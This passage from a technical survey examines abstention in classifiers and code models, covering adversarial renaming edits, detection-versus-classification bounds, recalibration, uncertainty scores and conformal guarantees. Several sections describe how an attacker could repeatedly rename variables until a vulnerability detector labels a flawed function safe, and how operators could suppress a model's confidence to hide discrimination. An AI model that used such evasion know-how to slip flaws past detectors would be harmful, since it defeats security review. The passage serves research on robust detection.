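Suppose that the first classifier labels an image $x$ correctly and, on every image within $\epsilon$ of it, either gives the same label or rejects. An attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $z$. The new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the first classifier accepts, then outputs the first classifier's label for that image. The search must succeed, because $x$ is accepted and is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$. Any accepted image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$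 from $x$, so its label is correct.

Searching every image in a neighbourhood would take far too long for this to be a practical classifier, but Tramèr uses the construction to check claims. If a paper reports a detector that works at a large distance, the construction implies a classifier that works at half that distance. If no known classifier comes close, the detector was probably tested with a weak attack. In the opposite direction, Chen and colleagues prove that, for two classes, any ordinary classifier can be turned into a rejecting one whose error at $\alpha=0$ and distance $\epsilon$ is no higher than the original's at $\epsilon/2$. The rejecting classifier declines every input within $\epsilon/2$ of the boundary between the labels.

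For programs, the factor of a half disappears if the number of edits is unlimited, because two sequences of edits combine into one that is also allowed. Suppose a model labels a function correctly under its original names and, under every renaming, either answers correctly or abstains. Someone given a renamed version could try renamings until the model answers, and that answer would be right. So apart from the computing time, abstaining safely under every renaming is as hard as answering correctly under every renaming. The argument needs reversible edits, such as renamings and changed constants. Inserted dead code is harder to handle, because the search must also find and delete it.

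This check doesn't cast doubt on the 2020 results. The GNT's score at a target of 100% would imply a slow classifier that is right under every edit on about 29% of samples. That is plausible, because a GGNN with adversarial training that always answers already reached 57.9% under the same random search, although a weak search inflates both numbers.

The construction also suggests a repair for forced abstention. If a model abstains after a programmer renames a variable, the editor could try a few other names in the background and show the predicted type if the model answers for one of them. At best, this would recover the 7 percentage points of coverage that the GGNN lost to edits. But some edits make the model answer incorrectly, and accepting the first answer after trying several names makes such an error more likely. In the 2020 test, that risk applied to about 1% of all samples, and a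 better search might find more. Requiring several names to lead to the same answer would lower the risk but recover less coverage.

### From pixels to programs

The way of counting and the need to search separately for wrong answers and forced abstentions both apply directly to code, since neither depends on inputs being images. The lesson from Chen and colleagues' comparison also applies, since a search that ignores the abstention rule can miss edits that get past it.

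Galil and El-Yaniv's attack may do a different amount of damage to code models. It relies on changes small enough to move the certainty score without changing the label, and it can always halve a step that goes too far. Renaming `hex` to `color` can't be halved, so if that edit flips the label, the attacker can only try a different one. On the other hand, a program offers thousands of possible names and endless insertions, and the attacker can combine any number of them. It is an open question which effect is larger for a code model's certainty score.

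The image attack needs the true label to know whether to raise or lower the score, which Galil and El-Yaniv name as an obstacle to large-scale attacks. This obstacle mostly disappears for code, because somebody who hides a flaw in a program already knows that the program is flawed. But a reviewer can see edits to code, unlike faint noise in an image. A condition such as `2 < 5` or an unused variable may attract the attention that the attacker wants to avoid, so the edits that matter most in a security test are those that look like normal work.

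Refinement gives code models a protection that ordinary image networks lack, since every pixel normally has some influence on every prediction.

Worst-case tests are still right for a vulnerability detector, but programmers who only want stable hints may not need them. Bielik and Vechev suggest training for the modifications developers commonly make, especially where a model can't withstand every possible one. Measuring how often ordinary refactorings make a model abstain would be more useful to these programmers than testing it on the worst of 1,300 random edits.

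None of the works discussed here tests a code model that abstains against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the abstention rule in mind. Bielik and Vechev's test did not target their selection function, and the attacks aimed at abstention were on images.

### Learning from an adversary's examples, and operators who misuse abstention

Some theoretical results give firmer guarantees under stricter assumptions. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) builds on 2023 work by Goel and colleagues about a learner that receives examples one at a time. For each example, the learner predicts one of two labels or abstains, then sees the correct label. An adversary may insert any number of examples of its choice, but their labels are correct. Every wrong label counts as an error, but abstaining counts as one only on examples that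 the adversary did not insert. The learner never finds out which examples were inserted, so it can't calculate its own abstention error.

The simplest case is a threshold on a line, where every point below some unknown value has label 0 and every point above it has label 1. The learner stores the highest point it has seen with label 0 and the lowest with label 1, and abstains on anything in between, so it never gives a wrong label. A new ordinary point falls into this gap only if it is closer to the threshold than all earlier ordinary points on its side. After $t$ ordinary points, the chance of this is at most $2/(t+1)$, so the learner abstains on at most about 15 of 1,000 ordinary points on average. The adversary's points have correct labels, so they can only narrow the gap.

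An edited program with an unchanged type is an example of this kind, since somebody chose it to cause trouble and its label is still correct. But a neural network has no such gap to use, and no known rule of this simple form determines types. The analysis also doesn't penalize the learner for abstaining on the adversary's examples, whereas a programmer who has renamed a variable still wants a type hint. Heinzler extends the analysis to thresholds with noisy labels, where one mislabelled point could make the learner rule out the true threshold, so it can no longer trust single examples. A target accuracy of 100% is similarly sensitive to single wrong labels.

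All these attacks come from the person who supplies the input. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser et al., 2025) considers an operator who abuses abstention. A lender could train its model to be uncertain about a particular group of applicants, then turn them away on the grounds that the model couldn't decide. The model stays accurate, so testing only its labels would not reveal the practice. The vendor of a code scanner could likewise make it abstain on programs that use a rival's library and blame the difficulty of the code.

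Rabanser and colleagues propose comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset, since a model that is right 95% of the time at a confidence of 60% has probably had its confidence suppressed. They combine this with cryptographic proofs that the reported scores come from the deployed model. The comparison works only if the reference data include the affected group. It also requires the model's confidence in the label itself. In Bielik and Vechev's scheme, the abstain probability depends on the payoff used in training, and at a payoff of 1 an honestly trained model may abstain on a type prediction that is right 95% of the time. An auditor would therefore need to know how the operator trained the model before treating such abstentions as evidence of abuse.

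## Abstention added after training in large code models

Bielik and Vechev's networks learned to label samples and to abstain in the same training run. Several 2026 papers on large code models instead apply a threshold to the confidence scores of a model that has already been trained, as softmax response does for image classifiers.

On ordinary inputs, it may matter little whether abstention is trained into a model or added afterward. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that the advantage of training a language model to abstain comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to answer. The image results fit this, since the network trained with the abstain loss was already more accurate when it answered everything. The difference matters more on edited programs, because adding a threshold doesn't reduce a model's reliance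 on variable names.

### Why the 2020 scheme doesn't transfer directly

Refinement deletes edges from a program graph, which large code models don't have because they read programs and requests as text.

The abstain loss needs the probability of the correct label. This works for predicting types, where one of nine labels is correct, but a request to write code can have endless correct answers. A program that adds up the numbers in a list, for example, can call a built-in function, use a loop or use recursion. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, judge a program by running tests on it, because comparing it with one reference program would count correct alternatives as mistakes. Adversarial training would have to run tests on the programs generated for every edited version of every request.

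Neither problem prevents a large model that only classifies code from learning an abstain label. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) proposes this, using either an extra class or a separate output layer, but its experiments cover only scores computed after training.

### What recalibration can and can't do

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 16 uncertainty scores on defect prediction, vulnerability detection and code generation. Some measure how evenly a model spreads probability over the labels, some measure the gap between the two most probable labels, and some measure how much the model's answers vary over repeated runs. Many scores correlated with correctness, but none was reliable on every task.

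A common remedy is recalibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, its answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, one can use held-out answers to fit a function that maps 0.8 to 0.6. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

Monotonic recalibration keeps the answers in the same order, apart from ties. Suppose a model gives four answers with scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and only the second is wrong. Recalibration might change the scores to 0.85, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55, but any threshold that excludes the wrong answer still excludes the two correct ones below it. At a given coverage, the model answers the same samples as before. Recalibration does make thresholds easier to interpret, because a score of 0.9 then corresponds to about nine correct answers in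 ten.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) measured this in a larger study, *Beyond Confidence*, on seven fine-tuned models, from CodeBERT to models with 7 billion parameters. For CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, isotonic regression cut the calibration error of one score from 12.9% to 2.2%, but the average accuracy over all levels of coverage stayed at about 75.4%. CodeBERT is right on 63% of the functions, so ranking them at random would give an average of about 63%, and ranking them perfectly would give about 92%. The score therefore achieves roughly 40% of the possible gain over random ranking, both before and after recalibration.

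A score can be useless even when its calibration error is low. If a model is right 84% of the time and the staircase collapses to one step, every answer gets a confidence of 0.84. The calibration error is then close to zero, but no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Confidence* reports such a collapse on defect prediction. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of mutual-information scores to below 1%, but their average accuracy was only 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.92 to 0.93 for the best scores.

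Two methods in the shorter paper did better on calibration. The first is a version of Platt scaling that gives wrong answers more weight during fitting. The second trains a small model to predict correctness from the network's raw label scores. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested the first on MBPP+, a set of Python programming tasks, and the second on defect prediction, where a model classifies a program as working, giving wrong output, running too long or crashing.

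| Task | Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Accuracy at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.223 | 0.072 | over 70% |
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama-7B | 0.108 | 0.045 | over 70% |
| Defect prediction | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.029 | 0.012 | over 90% |
| Defect prediction | Qwen-Coder-7B | 0.023 | 0.011 | over 90% |

On MBPP+, up to 30% of the accepted programs may still be wrong. Weighted Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores, so the raw confidence would have given the same accuracy at 80% coverage. The paper doesn't report how accurate the models are when they answer every task, so it's hard to tell how much abstaining helped.

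The result on defect prediction is stronger, because a model that reads the raw label scores can reorder the answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, DeepSeek-Coder-7B was right on 80% of the test programs. If the two papers used comparable models, the model would make about 20 mistakes on 100 programs, and at most 8 of them remain among the 80 answers. Most of the 20 declined programs, at least 12, would then have received a wrong label.

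Vulnerability detection leaves much less to work with. The seven models were right on 60% to 64% of the functions, while always answering "vulnerable" would be right on about 54% if the test functions have the same mix as the whole dataset. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives how much any model must abstain, however good its score. If it is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all inputs and at most a share $\alpha$ of its answers may be wrong, then

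$$\text{abstention rate}\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

For CodeBERT, with $\mu=0.367$ and a limit of 5%, this gives a minimum of 33%. Only a perfect score would reach it, and CodeBERT's scores are far from perfect.

### Handing declined cases to program analysis

In Rathnasuriya and Yang's approach, when a classifier abstains, the code is passed to static analysers, rule-based checks and program slicing (which reduces a program to the statements that can affect a chosen value). These tools examine its control flow, data dependencies and known security patterns, then confirm or reject the withheld label.

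When a model that writes code declines, the system's next step depends on the likely cause. If the request is vague, the system adds details or generates several candidates and reranks them. If the model doesn't know a library, the system supplies documentation and runs a compiler on the result. If the task is too hard, the system splits it into smaller ones. If the model is still uncertain after that, the system makes the abstention final. This part of the framework is still a plan, and the paper reports no results for it.

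Dividing the work between a model and hand-written rules is plausible for types, since the rules can ignore variable names. The benefit is less certain for vulnerabilities, since the analyser receives the functions that were difficult for the model, which may be difficult for the analyser too.

Sending declined cases to the analyser would also make forced abstention less useful to an attacker, who would gain only if the analyser missed the flaw too. It does not protect against evasion, in which the attacker gets the detector to give a wrong answer. If a detector answers on 800 of 1,000 functions with 90% accuracy, its 80 wrong answers never reach the analyser.

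### Scoring generated programs by how differently they behave

A model that writes code doesn't produce one probability for each possible behaviour of a program, so researchers often ask it for several programs and estimate its uncertainty from the differences among them. Earlier scores were mostly based on whether two programs differed at all. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) also measures how much they differ.

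Their method generates ten candidate programs for a task and runs each on the same ten inputs, which it creates by altering example inputs. Programs with the same result on every input form a group. The distance $d_{ij}$ between groups $i$ and $j$ is an average over the inputs. An input contributes 0 if the two outputs are equal and 1 if they differ or only one program crashes. If both crash, it contributes 0.8 for different errors and 0.6 for the same error. With $p_i$ as the share of programs in group $i$, the two scores are

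$$\text{SDE}=\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij},\qquad \text{DSDE}=\sum_{i\ne c}p_i\,d_{ci}$$

Here $c$ is the group containing the first program, which is the one the user would see. SDE measures disagreement among all the candidates, and DSDE measures how far the other candidates are from the first program.

He and colleagues compare two tasks, each with ten programs that split into groups of eight and two. The first task is to replace every digit of each number with the number's largest digit and add up the results. The second is to simulate pouring water between a glass and a mug.

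| | Digits | Glass and mug |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the group with the program shown | 8 | 2 |
| Distance between the groups | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| SDE | 0.016 | 0.160 |
| DSDE | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Program shown | correct | wrong |

A score based only on group sizes would be the same for both tasks. In the digits task, the two groups differ only on negative numbers, where the smaller group crashes. In the other task, the groups disagree on every input, and all ten programs are wrong. If all ten had been wrong in the same way, both scores would have been 0, indicating certainty despite the misunderstanding of the task.

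The main test used LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive programming tasks. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong program has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column has the best result among three earlier scores (DiffTrust, HonestCoder and semantic entropy).

| Model | Tasks solved at the first attempt | SDE | DSDE | Best earlier score |
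|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.8% | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.2% | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.646 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 60.5% | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.739 |

DSDE is ahead in every comparison, but the first two rows may share some data. HonestCoder's figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are identical to three decimals, both overall and at each level of difficulty, although one model solves far more tasks than the other. The new scores are also nearly identical for the two models.

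The scores are weaker where a model rarely fails or where correct programs can behave differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 95% of LiveCodeBench's easy tasks, and DSDE's AUROC there was 0.48, though this figure is unreliable because there were so few failures. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve several libraries and often allow more than one valid output, DSDE's AUROC was 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini.

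The abstention rule accepts a program if its uncertainty is at most a threshold $\tau$. He et al. chose $\tau$ for GPT-4o-mini by cross-validation, with a limit of 5% on the share of wrong programs accepted. On held-out tasks, the rule accepted 6.4% of wrong programs, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and its accuracy was 74.5%.

The paper doesn't report coverage, but it can be estimated. If accuracy means the share of accept-or-abstain decisions that are correct, and the model solves 49% of the held-out tasks, the rule accepts about 55% of the correct programs. Coverage is then about 30%, and about one in nine accepted programs is wrong. This error rate is higher than 6.4% because the limit applies to the share of wrong programs that are accepted, not the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

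### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Statistical methods leave a margin for misses like the 6.4% against a limit of 5%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used procedure called conformal risk control. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, it uses calibration samples to set the threshold.

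For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the answers and the mistakes among them, then computes the highest error rate compatible with those counts at a chosen level of confidence. It picks the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping this upper bound within the target. With a target of 10% and a confidence of 95%, four mistakes in 100 answers give a bound of 8.9% and pass, while five give 10.2% and fail. Even with no mistakes, a threshold needs at least 29 answers to pass.

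Salem and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions. One small model, Qwen3-4B, was wrong on 12.6% of the questions when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 10%, it answered 85% of the questions and was wrong on 7.0% of those on average. The error rate exceeded the target in 11% of trials, although the chosen confidence level allows only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. Another likely cause is that the procedure tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, which makes it more likely that a threshold passes by luck. The measured error rate also varies by chance because the test set is limited.

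Zhou and colleagues apply a related method to code generation, with a correction for testing many thresholds. Their system, CodeRefuser, has the model write 64 programs and 64 tests for a task, then groups the programs by their outputs. One version abstains if no group contains a large enough share of the programs. The system also discards tests on which most programs crash or the outputs vary widely. Without this step, three correct programs for Fibonacci numbers could look inconsistent because they treat a negative input differently.

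CodeRefuser limits the chance that three generated programs are all wrong. With the limit set at 0.2, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to refuse 30% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of short Python problems. When it instead used a threshold on perplexity, which measures how improbable the generated text is under the model, it had to refuse over 80%.

The 0.2 limit on average risk is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. A model whose programs are right only 42% of the time has about a 0.2 chance of failing three times in a row, so CodeRefuser could accept tasks on which a single attempt usually fails. The average also counts refused tasks as zero risk, so if 30% of tasks are refused, the average risk on accepted tasks can be as high as 0.29.

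### Why an adversary breaks the guarantee

These guarantees assume that calibration and test samples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their probabilities. A change in the source of the samples can break the guarantee even without an attacker. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the standard procedure exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. *X-LocVul* (2026), a study of vulnerability detection in C and C++, reports that a threshold chosen in one period can become unusable in another, even if the model still ranks functions better than chance. Zhou and colleagues found little decline when they calibrated on MBPP and tested on another Python benchmark, HumanEval, but those tasks were not chosen to fool the model.

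A detector's calibrated error rate does not apply when someone edits a program in response to the model's answers. Suppose a random renaming has a 1% chance of making a calibrated detector label a particular flawed function "safe" with a score above the threshold. A contributor who tries 100 independent renamings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can submit that version. The calibration set contains functions as their authors wrote them, whereas the contributor chose this version because the detector mislabels it, so the two come from different distributions.

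One possible fix is to run the search for damaging edits during calibration too. A calibration sample would count as an error if the model gave any edited version a wrong label with a score above the threshold. If the search worked the same way for every sample, calibration and test samples would again be exchangeable. The guarantee would then limit the share of new samples on which that search finds a wrong answer that the model accepts. It would still not cover an attacker with a better search, and counting errors this strictly would make the model abstain more often.

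### Were the scores tested on rewritten programs?

The code model experiments in this section did not apply label-preserving edits to their benchmark programs and tasks. A search found no 2025 or 2026 papers that measure a code model's confidence, or test selective vulnerability detection, under such edits, but it was too brief to rule them out. This section therefore has no figures to compare with the 2020 scheme's coverage under attack.

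Indirect evidence suggests that the scores would change. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were highly sensitive to structural rewrites when they predicted programs' outputs, and a confidence score computed from the same network is unlikely to be more stable than its answers. Rewording the prompt that produces a score can also change the score while the answers stay the same. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked language models whether their own answers to multiple-choice questions were correct and used the reply as a confidence score. For one small model on a test of common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.548 with one wording of the question about correctness and 0.620 with another.

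SDE and DSDE run the candidate programs and group them by their outputs, so differences in variable names between candidates don't affect the scores. But the model may write different candidates if a programmer renames a function in the code it has to extend. The new candidates might disagree more, which could force an abstention, or they might all make the same mistake, which would bring the uncertainty down to zero. Testing for this would require rewriting each request in ways that leave the correct behaviour unchanged and generating new candidates for every version. With ten candidates per version, 100 rewrites of each LiveCodeBench task would take about a million generated programs, though He and colleagues found that three candidates and three inputs kept about 93% of the AUROC.
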